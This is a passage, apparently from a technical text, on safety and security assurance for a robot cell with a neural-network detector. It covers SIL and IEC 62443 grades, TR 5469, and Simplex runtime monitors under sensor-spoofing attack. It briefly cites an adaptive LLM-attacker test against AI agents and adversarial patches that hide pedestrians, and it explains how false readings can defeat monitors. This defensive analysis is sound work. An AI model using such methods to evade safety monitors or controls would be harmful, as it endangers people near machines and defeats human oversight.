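Random testing is poor at finding such situations. Ron and colleagues admitted a program to their experiment only if it passed 200 random tests, but a program with the average failure rate would pass all 200 about 93% of the time. If a fault affects one input in 10 million, even a million random tests would miss it about 90% of the time. Such a fault might cause few accidents, but an attacker who finds it by studying the code can trigger it every time.

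Attackers also adapt to controls, so an intruder who finds a keyed code protecting the stop distance may try the bypass instead. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, presents a test for AI agents in which an attacking language model sees the defender's responses and changes its approach between rounds. The attacker's first attempt succeeded 0% to 1% of the time. A real attacker can keep trying, and 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would give a 63% chance of at least one success, even if the attacker learned nothing between them.

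Attack estimates can also go out of date overnight. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the search for a new security hole from the period after someone finds it, when intruders may exploit it intensively until the owner fixes it. In the scoring table, publishing the tool cuts the total from 25 points to 4. Hardware failure rates can become outdated too, for example if the owner moves the arm to a hotter room, but a published exploit affects every cell with the same software at once.

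### Errors in trained models

The cell's neural network makes systematic errors, because it normally gives the same output for the same image. Engineers can still measure how often it misses people in a set of test images. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) similarly treats a trained sign detector's misses as random failures with a constant probability in its safety analysis, while acknowledging that the detector is deterministic. This is reasonable if the uncertainty is about which images the detector will see. The resulting rate depends on that supply of images as well as on the detector, so it would change if the supply did.

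Repeated images may not give the network independent chances to detect someone. Suppose the network misses a technician in 2% of frames, and the arm fails to slow only if the network misses her in three consecutive frames. If the misses were independent, the arm would fail to slow 8 times in a million. But a technician who is crouching in one frame will probably be crouching in the next. If the network consistently misses her in that position, the probability of failure stays at 2%, which is 2,500 times higher.

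Adding a second detector helps only where the two make different mistakes. In an example from *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026), two detectors process an image of a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Combining their results can get at most two of the three objects right, because no voting rule can recover the dog. Choosing better models does not guarantee that their mistakes will differ more. In tests of language models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

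The 2% miss rate no longer applies when an opponent chooses what the camera sees. A pattern designed to hide a person from the network may make it miss her almost every time. A different type of detector may resist that pattern, but the evidence is mixed. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a pattern made to hide pedestrians from one detector in the YOLO family succeeded 87% of the time against another YOLO model. Patterns made for YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN, a different type of detector. But patterns made for a third type succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, so the protection depended on which detector the attacker started with. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), using a different attack method, reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions. The builders therefore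 can't assume that using two types of detector will keep an attacker's success rate as low as 4% to 30%.

### How far security can be quantified

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability can describe deliberate attacks because it can express the system owner's uncertainty about what an attacker will do, even though the attacker may know. They suggest measuring security by the average time to the first successful intrusion, much as engineers measure the average time to a hardware failure. Some safety standards already require an estimate of this kind. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* reproduces clauses that require a description of the likelihood of security events that affect a plant's safety system.

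How reliable such an estimate is depends on the kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini think that vandalism by large numbers of people can produce enough data for forecasts, but that extrapolating to a one-off attack by a hostile government is "close to impossible". Insurance claims could likewise help an insurer estimate losses from common crimes across thousands of firms, but would be little help in estimating the chance that a particular contractor will tamper with a particular robot. Insurers' records are also of past attacks, and attackers change their methods.

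Red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker, estimate how often an attack succeeds once somebody tries it, for a given team, budget and number of attempts. Jain and colleagues' low first-attempt figure shows why the number of attempts has to be stated. Even a well-designed exercise cannot measure how often real attackers will try.

The builders can still use probability to choose between designs without that missing number. Let *a* be the chance that someone attacks the cell this year with an exploit that disables the first channel. If the second channel is identical, the chance of losing both is also *a*. If it is different and the attack defeats it only 30% of the time, the chance is 0.3*a*. The different channel cuts the risk from this attack by 70%, whether *a* is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, and the builders can use this to justify paying for the mat. To show that the remaining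 risk is tolerable, however, they need a value for *a*, which they can't get from the relay's failure rate or the feasibility score.

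## What proof each discipline demands of a control

The safety team has to show that the robot cell's stop function works, and the security team has to show that it can withstand an attack, even though nobody knows how likely an attack is. Both teams need assurance, meaning grounds for justified confidence that a claim about the system holds. Both disciplines grade their demands in numbered levels, and several of the scales run from 1 to 4, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. Some scales grade how rarely a function fails, some how capable an attacker it withstands, and some how carefully people built and checked it.

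### Safety integrity levels

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be. IEC 61508 gives each grade two ranges. The first covers the average probability that a function fails when needed, and applies to functions needed at most once a year, such as an emergency valve. The second covers the number of dangerous failures per hour, and applies to functions in frequent or continuous use. The on-demand figures below come from *SIL Calculations* (2024), a workshop by the 61508 Association, an industry group. The hourly figures come from the instrument maker PR electronics.

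| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Hourly upper limit, as one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 years |

People walk close to the arm several times a day, so the builders would use the hourly figures. If people rarely came near it and the on-demand figures applied, a single stop channel that fails on 1 demand in 100 would reach only SIL 1. Adding the second channel would bring the function into the SIL 3 range if 5% of failures come from shared causes, but only to SIL 2 if 15% do, so uncertainty in that estimate can change the result by a whole level.

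A worked example from the 61508 Association also shows how much these figures depend on assumptions. Three pressure transmitters, duplicated electronics and two valves protect a plant from excess pressure. The first calculation gives one failure in 777 demands, with the valves contributing about four-fifths of the failure probability. Allowing for more shared failures changes this to one in 717. The last calculation no longer assumes that yearly tests find every fault. Opening and closing a valve doesn't reveal an internal leak, for example, so the test catches only about 85% of valve faults. This gives one failure in 295 demands. All three results are in the SIL 2 range, but the last failure probability is more than twice the first.

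These figures cover only random hardware failures. Ladkin's (2019) mailing-list post *IEC TR 63069* explains that, for design mistakes, developers have to show a "systematic capability" that matches the SIL by using methods listed in the standard's tables. The software in a SIL 3 function, for example, needs systematic capability 3. A SIL claim therefore needs a record of how developers worked as well as a calculation for hardware failures.

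ISO 26262 has its own grades for cars, called automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), which run from A to D (the strictest). Engineers choose one by considering how severe an injury could be, how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid harm. Even safety scales are not directly equivalent to each other. Ladkin (2016), in the post *Fwd: Rethinking Safety and Security*, criticised an article for equating ASILs with the levels used in aircraft electronics. The aircraft levels grade how critical a component is, whereas a safety integrity level (SIL) is a reliability requirement on a function.

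### Security levels

The security levels (SL) in IEC 62443 describe attackers. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, gives the definitions:

- SL 1 is protection against casual or accidental violations.
- SL 2 is protection against deliberate attackers who use simple means and have few resources, general skills and low motivation.
- SL 3 is protection against attackers who use sophisticated means and have moderate resources, skills specific to industrial control systems and moderate motivation.
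- SL 4 is protection against attackers with the same kind of means and skills as in SL 3, but with extensive resources and high motivation.

Engineers divide a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements, and conduits, which are the controlled connections between zones. Each zone gets seven security levels (SLs), one each for authentication, use control, system integrity, data confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events and resource availability. One of IEC's examples is (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), for a zone where secrecy matters little. Four possible levels for each of the seven requirements allow 4⁷, or 16,384, combinations, so "SL 3" alone doesn't fully describe a zone's security.

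IEC 62443 also distinguishes the security level a zone needs, the level its components could provide and the level it achieves. The cell's monitor may be capable of SL 2 for authentication, but it will not achieve SL 2 while the factory password still works. If an old sensor cannot check passwords at all, the standard lets the owner compensate in another way, for example by locking the sensor in a cabinet. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026) points out that security levels set a target for a zone but do not determine the rules that control its network traffic.

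The lowest security level, SL 1, overlaps considerably with safety work. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) found that railway safety standards directly cover more than half of its 41 requirements. Railway safety systems usually meet another quarter as good practice. Most of the rest concern keeping the system available or tracing who did what. The overlap makes sense because SL 1 covers operator errors and foreseeable misuse, which safety engineers already have to consider.

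### Grading the work behind a control

The Common Criteria, published as ISO/IEC 15408, grade how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. The developer writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against what, and an evaluator checks the product against it. The seven evaluation assurance levels (EAL) run from basic functional testing at EAL1 to a formally verified design at EAL7. In the 2026 edition, Part 5 contains these levels, and Part 3, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), contains the individual assurance requirements that make them up.

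A high EAL gives confidence only in the claims in the security target. Suppose the cell's monitor keeps its secret key in a chip with a high EAL. The evaluation may show that an intruder is very unlikely to extract the key, but it does not cover an intruder who logs in with a technician's password.

Wooderson (2026), in *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, notes that evaluators use the Common Criteria for smartcards, smart meters and the devices that record truck drivers' hours. Critics often complain that evaluation is slow, expensive and hard to extend to the variety of car parts. But accredited laboratories produce comparable results, and several customers can share the cost of evaluating one component.

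The car industry is drafting a specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, that separates the rigour of the work from the strength of the result. A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) sets the rigour. Engineers choose it based on how much damage an attack could do and by what route an attacker could reach the target. Lightman's *Overview of PAS 8475* lists three levels in the draft: basic, intermediate and advanced. The levels differ in which activities developers carry out, how deep and formal those activities are, and how independent the reviewers must be.

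Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) specifies how strong the controls must be, expressed as the feasibility rating an attack should have once they are in place. Lightman, who co-chairs the project group, gives the example of a carmaker buying a component that will sit behind a secure gateway. The carmaker asks the supplier for TAF 1 on the component's communication path, which means reducing attack feasibility to medium, without having to reveal the rest of the car's design. For the cell's keyed code, a TAF would set how hard it must be to change the stop distance, and a CAL would set how thoroughly the developers must design and test the code.

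The committee planned to publish PAS 8475 in early 2026, but *Road vehicles* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards institute DIN, still listed it as a draft in July. The draft includes TAF only in an informative annex, so carmakers could follow the specification without using TAF.

### Why SIL 3 does not convert into SL 3

SIL 3 limits how often a safety function may fail, while SL 3 specifies the kind of attacker a zone must withstand. Builders can't convert one into the other because they don't know how often attacks by such attackers happen and succeed.

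An early draft of IEC 62443-3-2, the part of the standard on risk assessment, nevertheless tried to calculate security levels much as safety engineers calculate risk reduction. Analysts would rate the likelihood and the impact of an attack from 1 to 5 and multiply them to get a risk, R. They would then divide R by 4, which the draft treated as the tolerable risk, and calculate the target level:

SL = min(4, ⌊R/4 − 1/4⌋)

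The half-brackets mean rounding down, so a risk of 8 gives SL 1 and a risk of 9 gives SL 2. The draft failed its vote. Braband objected that the ratings are only ranks, so an impact of 4 need not be twice as bad as an impact of 2, and multiplying ranks has no defined meaning. The draft also did not justify the tolerable risk of 4, and its formula produced one number where the standard needs seven. Even with better ratings, the draft would still treat a security level as an amount of risk reduction, while the rest of the standard defines security levels by type of attacker.

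The cell's stop function shows how the two kinds of grade differ. Suppose the hazard analysis calls for the function to meet SIL 2. The safety team adds up the dangerous failure rates of the sensors, monitor and cut-off, allows for shared causes, and checks that the total is below one per million hours. It also has to document how the developers specified, reviewed and tested the monitor's software.

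For security, a team could use CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft European standard (prEN 50742) on protecting machines from corrupted software and data. The draft states that nobody can predict whether someone will try to exploit a given vulnerability, so designers must leave that probability out. They instead give each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3, based on how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much the function reduces risk. SRSL0 is for completely isolated functions, and SRSL3 is for functions that are very easy to attack, such as some reachable from the internet.

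While the maintenance interface is online and still has its factory password, the stop function would probably need SRSL3. If the owner disconnects the interface and restricts access to it, SRSL1 or SRSL2 may be enough. The SIL requirement stays the same, because disconnecting the interface doesn't change the arm's weight or speed.

The SRSL also affects whether the builders need the keyed code. At SRSL2, the monitor may use an ordinary checksum for its regular checks of the stop distance, although the draft also requires changes to be authorised. SRSL3 requires a cryptographic check, and the draft's examples include both keyed codes and cryptographic hashes. An unkeyed hash stored next to the stop distance would have the same weakness as the checksum.

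CENELEC's draft also lets manufacturers follow IEC 62443 instead of using SRSLs. Every machine safety function then gets the same security levels: 2 for authentication, use control, integrity and availability, 1 for data flow and response to events, and none for confidentiality. Because a SIL 1 stop and a SIL 3 stop get the same levels, no table is needed to convert SILs to security levels.

| | Safety grade | Security grade |
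|---|---|---|
| Requirement for the cell's stop | SIL 2 | SRSL3 while the interface is online, or the fixed IEC 62443 levels |
| Meaning | Less than one dangerous failure per million hours | Protection suited to the ease of attack, or to a given type of attacker |
| Main evidence | Failure data, estimates of shared causes, development records | Threat assessment, design of the controls, attempts to break them |
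| A flaw the grade can miss | The factory password still works | The relay is worn |

The security team must also produce some safety evidence, because CENELEC's draft requires designers to check that cryptography does not dangerously delay a safety function. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) reports measurements of this delay on a type of wireless link that could connect the cell's distance sensors. Cryptography added an average of 0.36 milliseconds, in which an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels less than half a millimetre. The effect on capacity was larger. Each radio track could serve eight ordinary devices, but only four devices using safety messages, and only two once those messages also carried an authentication code.

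The scales do overlap in how they grade people's work, and Wooderson shows how their rules on independent assessment could line up. For ASIL C and a proposed CAL 2, the assessor could not report to the developers' direct superior. For ASIL D and CAL 3, the assessor would have to be independent of the department's management, resources and release authority. A company could reasonably use one policy for both scales. But a well-reviewed brake controller can still be easy to attack if its requirements never included resisting attackers.

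### How evidence ages

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. It applies to one configuration, which for the cell includes particular sensors, one version of the monitor's software and a limit of 1.0 m. If nobody changes that configuration or how the cell is used, most of the evidence stays valid for years. The hardware wears out, but engineers can plan for this. The 61508 Association's calculation includes the interval between tests and the longer interval after which someone restores the equipment to as-new condition, because faults that the tests miss build up until then.

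Security evidence, like the attack ratings, can lapse as soon as somebody finds a new vulnerability. A penetration test shows only that particular testers failed to break in with the methods they had at the time. Railways have to plan for new vulnerabilities over a long time because, as Braband notes, their contracts usually demand support for over 25 years. Because new vulnerabilities can change the risk, the draft PAS 8475 bases CALs on relatively stable factors instead, so a newly published exploit may call for stronger controls without changing the rigour that developers have to apply. IEC TS 63074 has an annex on what should trigger a new security risk assessment of a machine, according to the contents list in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*.

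Owners usually respond to a new vulnerability by installing a patch, but this changes the configuration that the safety assessors approved. At a minimum, someone has to work out which of the old safety evidence still applies.

CENELEC's draft requires machines to log changes to safety settings and software, and to keep each record for at least five years. An assessor could use the log to check whether the cell still matches its safety case, and an investigator could use it to find out when a setting was changed from 1.0 m to 0.2 m.

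### Where trained models fit

The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes according to whether engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs. For Class I, existing functional safety standards are enough. For Class II, those standards cover only part of the work, but engineers can fill the gap with additional requirements and methods. For Class III, no known methods fill the gap. One system can contain technology from several classes. The ordinary software libraries that run the cell's neural network could be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

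TR 5469 also defines usage levels, which describe the role of the AI. The examples from the cell are illustrative.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | The network itself triggers the stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions | A model warns that a distance sensor is getting dirty |
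| B1 | Used only in development, where the resulting function can make automated decisions | A model generates the monitor's stopping rules |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The network slows the arm, so the monitor has to act less often |
| D | Outside the safety function, and unable to affect it | A fully separated model predicts when the gripper will need replacing |

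The cell's network matches TR 5469's example of level C because it affects how often the monitor has to act. The monitor can stop the arm without the network, which might suggest level D. But if a new version of the network no longer slows the arm near people, the monitor will have to act more often, and it could fail each time.

The rules that apply depend on both class and usage level. Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology must meet additional requirements at levels A1 to C, and TR 5469 offers no adequate set of methods for Class III at those levels. The model must also finish learning before it enters service at levels A1 to C. At level D, existing standards are enough for all three classes and the model may keep learning, because it cannot affect the safety function.

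Where engineers can't directly show compliance with existing standards, TR 5469 proposes working through three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from human experts, and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, engineers define the properties they want, choose methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. For the cell, they might require enough pictures of crouching people at the first stage, consistent results from repeated training at the second, and detection within a fixed time at the third. They then need an overall argument that connects these criteria to the risk to people near the arm. The properties TR 5469 discusses also include resilience to malicious inputs.

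### Why test accuracy is not an integrity level

Suppose the builders want the network itself to stop the arm (level A1), and it finds the person in 99.9% of test images. This result does not establish SIL 2, although a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like it, because the rate is per image and a SIL limits failures per hour or per occasion when the arm has to stop. Crouching people may also be rarer in the test images than in the workshop. The camera, computer and power cut-off can fail too, and a test score does not show the systematic capability that a SIL requires.

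Testing the whole stop function under realistic conditions would give better evidence, but it takes many tests. If the function fails with probability p on each independent demand, the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, the builders need about 3,000 tests without a failure, because a function that fails 1 in 1,000 times would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. Showing with the same confidence that the function meets the hourly limit for SIL 3 would take about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or roughly 3,400 years for one cell. A thousand identical cells could accumulate those hours in under three and a half years if the network and working conditions stayed the same.

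Those conditions may not last. TR 5469 uses "data drift" for a change in a model's inputs relative to its training data. If the company gives its workers new hooded jackets, the network may miss more people although nobody has changed the cell. Freezing the configuration preserves much of the evidence for conventional software, but does not do the same for a trained model. Letting the model keep learning would not solve the problem either, because its behaviour would move away from what engineers had tested.

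Belliardi's May 2026 list of difficulties with machine learning and AI agents covers both safety and security. Probabilistic behaviour makes risk hard to quantify, and engineers may be unable to reproduce an incident or audit a decision. These problems are most serious for autonomous agents whose output can vary even when the input doesn't. If the cell had saved the camera frames and the exact version of its network, investigators could usually reproduce a miss by the network, but they might still be unable to explain it.

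Belliardi also warns that engineers may have to retrain a model on new data instead of patching one component, and this warning applies fully to the cell. A programmer can often correct one faulty line in the monitor and work out which functions depend on it. Retraining the network to recognise crouching people, or to resist a pattern that hides them, may change how it responds to people who are standing or carrying boxes. The safety team would then have to repeat its detection tests, and the security team to look again for inputs that fool the network.

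## When an attacker can reach the safety monitor

Repeating every test whenever the network changes is expensive, so safety engineers prefer designs in which nobody's safety depends on the network's output being correct. The robot cell already has such a design, because its monitor can stop the arm without the network. This design works well when the network makes mistakes, but less well when an intruder can alter the monitor or its readings.

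### The runtime monitor pattern

A runtime monitor watches a less trusted component and hands control to a safe fallback when a limit is near. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers devised in the 1990s to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. A high-performance controller, now often a neural network, operates the equipment but has no safety guarantee. A safe controller does less and may only be able to stop the equipment. The monitor selects which controller is in charge.

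The monitor has to act while the fallback can still help. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, warns that engineers often confuse conditions that are still safe with conditions from which the fallback can recover. Suppose the gap between the arm and a person walking towards it can shrink by 0.6 m before the arm stops. Someone 0.5 m away is still unhurt, but braking may no longer prevent a collision. The builders' limit of 1.0 m leaves a margin of 0.4 m.

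Nesti and colleagues calculated such a limit for a pendulum that a motor keeps balanced upright. They conservatively estimated the region from which the safe controller could recover the pendulum and described it with an index, xᵀPx, where x lists the pendulum's angles and speeds and P is a matrix that sets the region's shape. The index is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and 1 at the edge of the region. The monitor switched to the safe controller when the index reached 1 and returned control to the neural network only when it fell below 0.1, to keep the controllers from swapping back and forth.

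### Why safety engineers like it

The pattern requires much less proof because, as Al-Eryani points out, engineers don't have to verify the learned controller, only the fallback and the rule for switching to it, which are both small and predictable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise recommends enforcing limits while a system runs, because complete verification of realistic systems with learned parts is not yet feasible.

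*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) applies the pattern to a car battery. A neural network estimates the battery's charge from its voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and in extreme cases catch fire. A simple monitor checks voltage and temperature, and blocks the estimate when it could lead to runaway heating. The strictest safety requirements apply to the monitor, which engineers can realistically build to a high safety integrity level.

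The monitor can take over all of the network's safety requirements only if it can intervene in every type of network failure. In the battery design, the network keeps some requirements, such as coping with a sensor that is stuck on a plausible value. Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by forcing single bits of its input data to 0 or 1, and found that faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors. The monitor also reads voltage, so one false voltage reading could cause errors in both. Skoglund and colleagues left the monitor's effectiveness to future work.

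Nesti and colleagues attacked a learned controller. They ran a small rover down a corridor with its neural network and safety monitor on the same computer, separated by a hypervisor, which is software that divides a computer into isolated virtual machines. The monitor used only a laser distance sensor. It capped the rover's speed at 1.5 m/s near an obstacle and 1 m/s when nearer still, and stopped the rover if the obstacle was very close. When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds.

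To imitate an intruder, the researchers then doubled the speeds that the network requested. The rover weaved, and the monitor slowed it whenever it came too near a wall, but it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop. Nesti and colleagues concede that this might not count as a proper cyberattack. They also tested only an intruder in the network's half of the computer. The monitor's half had no internet access, and they assumed that nobody could interfere with it.

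A monitor need not slow the machine's computer much. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) measured an average delay of 0.028 milliseconds for the switching decision on a mobile robot, and a maximum of 4.13 milliseconds. The bigger drawback is that simple monitors are often crude. The cell's monitor, for example, stops the arm for trolleys too.

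*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) calls this limited performance a major bottleneck. Designers normally forbid monitors to use the output of a learned component, but the paper derives conditions under which a monitor can use it and stay safe. Using that output would let the cell's monitor ignore trolleys. It would also give an intruder who can fool the network a possible way to influence the monitor, so the builders would have to check that the conditions still hold when an intruder chooses the network's mistakes.

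### The layers of the stop

"The monitor stops the arm" combines several claims, which the table lists separately. An intruder needs only one of them to be false. The table includes the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because they affect how often the monitor has to act.

| Layer | What the safety team asks | What the security team asks | Discipline it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
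| Stop logic | Does the arm stop whenever a reading falls below the limit? | Can anyone alter the program? | Mainly safety |
| Sensor readings | Does a worn, dirty or misaligned sensor still give the right distance, or else stop the arm? | Can anyone make a sensor report a false distance? | Both |
| Stored stop distance | Does 1.0 m give the arm enough room to stop? | Who can change the number? | Both |
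| Network weights | How often does the network fail to slow the arm? | Can anyone copy or alter the weights? | Mainly security |
| Access to the bypass | Can a technician leave it on by mistake? | Who can switch it on? | Both |
| Updates | Does the new version still stop the arm in time? | Does the new version really come from the manufacturer? | Both |

Safety engineers know how to prove the stop logic correct, but an intruder may not need to touch it. They can instead change the threshold it compares against, or switch on the bypass so that the result of the comparison has no effect. A layer's role in both safety and security doesn't determine which team owns it.

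The weights are mainly a security matter only because the network sits outside the safety function. Altering them can still lead to injury, although copying them does not. Suppose the monitor fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and the network normally slows the arm well enough that the monitor has to act only once a day. The monitor will fail about once every 1,000 days. If somebody alters the weights so that the monitor has to act 50 times a day, it will fail about once every 20 days, even though nobody has tampered with the monitor itself.

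Locks, passwords and signatures can protect the program, the stored number, the bypass and the updates. Sensor readings are harder to protect because they come from outside the computer.

### How many false readings a monitor can survive

Earlier guarantees for the pattern assumed that the monitor sees the true state of the system, or that its errors are random with a known rate. Al-Eryani asked how much of the guarantee still holds when an attacker chooses the errors. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a trained model shifts traffic between radio cells, and a monitor switches to a simpler controller before a cell becomes overloaded. Many of the measurements depend on reports from handsets, which anyone can buy.

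The result applies beyond this setting. Suppose an attacker can corrupt up to q channels, where a channel is any source of measurements, and assume for now that the uncorrupted channels have no noise. A monitor that triggers the fallback only when the system has crossed its limit can then guarantee safety if and only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant output after *any* 2q channels are removed. In the robot cell, that output is the distance to the nearest person.

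Suppose three sensors all measure that distance and an intruder controls one of them, so q is 1 and 2q is 2. If any two sensors are removed, the remaining one still gives the distance, so the condition holds. If the person is 0.4 m away, two sensors read 0.4 m whatever the third one reports. The monitor is designed to assume that at most one sensor is compromised, so it uses the reading that two sensors share and stops the arm.

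With two sensors, removing two leaves none. Suppose one reads 0.4 m and the other 1.5 m. The arm must stop if the person is at 0.4 m and the second reading is false, but it need not stop if the person is at 1.5 m and the first reading is false. Both explanations fit the readings equally well, and a better program wouldn't help because the readings don't contain the information needed to choose between them.

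The number is 2q instead of q because the monitor has to compare two explanations, each of which may assume that a different set of q channels is compromised. Suppose an intruder controls two of four sensors, and the readings are 0.4, 0.4, 1.5 and 1.5 m. Either pair could be the false one, so the monitor can't trust any of the four sensors. A fifth sensor outside the intruder's control would show which pair is correct. For sensors that all measure the same thing, tolerating q compromised sensors therefore takes at least 2q + 1 sensors.

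The "only if" half of the result also depends on the assumption that the attacker can steer the system into the danger that the false readings hide. In the cell, the attacker would have to make the arm move towards someone as well as corrupt a sensor. The assumption failed in 5 of the 14 configurations that Al-Eryani tried, because the learned controller had too few ways to act on the system.

Real sensors are noisy, which forces the builders to leave a gap between the distance at which the arm must stop and the distance beyond which it can always keep working. Al-Eryani's condition for the size of this gap is:

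gap ≥ 2v / γ

Here v is a bound on the noise, and γ measures how strongly the remaining channels respond to a change in the safety-relevant output after removing the 2q channels whose loss weakens that response most. In the three-sensor example, γ is 1 because the one remaining sensor's reading changes by exactly as much as the distance does. If each uncompromised sensor can be wrong by up to 0.05 m, the gap is 0.10 m. The arm will always stop for a person within 1.0 m and will never stop needlessly when everyone is more than 1.10 m away. With only two sensors, γ is 0 and no gap is large enough.

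### Trusted channels

Al-Eryani's main example was a simulated ring of six radio cells. Six channels carried measurements derived from handsets, and the others were counters inside the base stations, which a handset's owner cannot forge. With three counters, the monitor could tolerate two corrupted channels if any of the nine might be corrupt. If the attacker could not reach the counters, the monitor could tolerate the corruption of all six handset channels.

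The number jumps because the three counters alone are enough to work out the state of the network, so the monitor does not need the handsets. Two counters are not enough, and with two the monitor could tolerate only one corrupted channel even if the attacker could reach neither counter. The monitor also tolerated more corrupted channels when the safety question was narrower. With two counters, it tolerated one when it had to protect all six cells, two when it had to protect a particular cell, and three when only the total load mattered.

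These figures come from a simplified model of one small radio network, and Al-Eryani presents the mechanisms, rather than the numbers, as the findings. The model favours the attacker in some ways, such as by assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the network behaves. In simulations where that knowledge was off by 1%, the monitor could detect the deception in 92% of cases. The model also favours the defender by assuming that the attacker always corrupts the same channels, when switching between channels can defeat some designs that would otherwise resist the attack.

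The mechanism suggests that one channel an intruder can't reach may protect the cell better than several he can. The pressure-sensitive mat from the redundancy example is a candidate if it covers the whole danger area. It doesn't use the distance sensors, so the arm would stop even if all of them gave false readings. Adding more sensors of the same model might achieve very little, because q counts channels rather than attacks, and one exploit could corrupt them all.

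### An authenticated reading can still be false

If the builders put the keyed code on every sensor message, it would protect the messages on their way to the monitor, but it wouldn't show that the measurements in them match what is happening on the workshop floor. A sensor knocked out of line will send authenticated measurements of the wrong part of the room, whether a careless cleaner or the former contractor moved it.

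Al-Eryani makes the same point about handsets, which can accurately report a poor signal or a heavy load that their owners created on purpose. These reports pass every cryptographic check because nobody has forged anything. Many measurements fall between genuine and forged, such as an average that a base station calculates correctly from inputs an attacker has influenced.

An attacker who changes real conditions is less dangerous than one who falsifies reports to the monitor, because the monitor still receives accurate information. Al-Eryani simulated an attacker who only added real traffic to one radio cell. The system stayed within its limits with up to two extra sessions per period but exceeded them with five. Even then, the monitor detected the problem and switched correctly, but the fallback couldn't handle the load. The equivalent in the workshop is someone running at the arm faster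 than the builders allowed for, so that the brakes are too slow even though the sensors and monitor work correctly.

Checking sources against each other can also fail to detect an attack. Al-Eryani built a monitor that scored five software agents by how well their reports agreed. When one agent made a mistake, its score fell from 1.00 to 0.02. When an attacker fed the agents false measurements that were consistent with each other, every agent reasoned correctly from what it received, and no score fell below 0.48 even as the system went far outside its limits. A monitor that reads only the agents' messages has no source outside the attacker's reach, so by Al-Eryani's result it can't tolerate even one corrupted channel.

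### Needless stops as an attack

A monitor can always make the arm safer by stopping it more often. If one sensor reads 0.4 m and the other reads 1.5 m, the monitor can stop the arm just in case. As long as at most one sensor is wrong, the arm will then stop whenever a person is within 1.0 m. But an intruder who can make one sensor report 0.4 m can then stop production whenever he likes, even when nobody is near the arm.

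A monitor that stops the arm whenever the sensors disagree will sometimes stop it unnecessarily. A better monitor considers every explanation that fits the readings and stops the arm only if at least one of them puts a person within the limit. If the sensors read 1.5 m and 2.5 m, the first monitor stops the arm, while the second lets it run because nobody is too close under either explanation.

Al-Eryani compared these approaches in a simulated attack on the radio network, where a load above 1 was unsafe. One monitor chose a single explanation and let the attacker influence the choice. It never switched to the fallback, and the load reached 52.9. The monitor that reacted to any disagreement switched at step 5, and the one that considered every explanation kept the learned controller running until step 13. Both kept the load below 1. Al-Eryani describes fitting one estimate to all the readings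 as current practice. A simple monitor that did this also kept the load below 1, but it had no guarantee of doing so.

Even with the best of these monitors, an attacker who can push the system close to its limit can force a switch to the fallback whenever they choose. Al-Eryani counts this as an improvement, because the attack now causes a visible loss of service instead of a hidden safety failure.

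How good that trade-off is depends on what the fallback does. A robot arm can usually stop safely where it is, but a balanced pendulum needs a fallback that keeps balancing it, and a car on a motorway may not be safe if it halts. Repeated stops also put pressure on people, such as the production manager who wanted fewer stoppages, so an attacker who keeps stopping the arm may lead the owner to disable the monitor.

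### Triton

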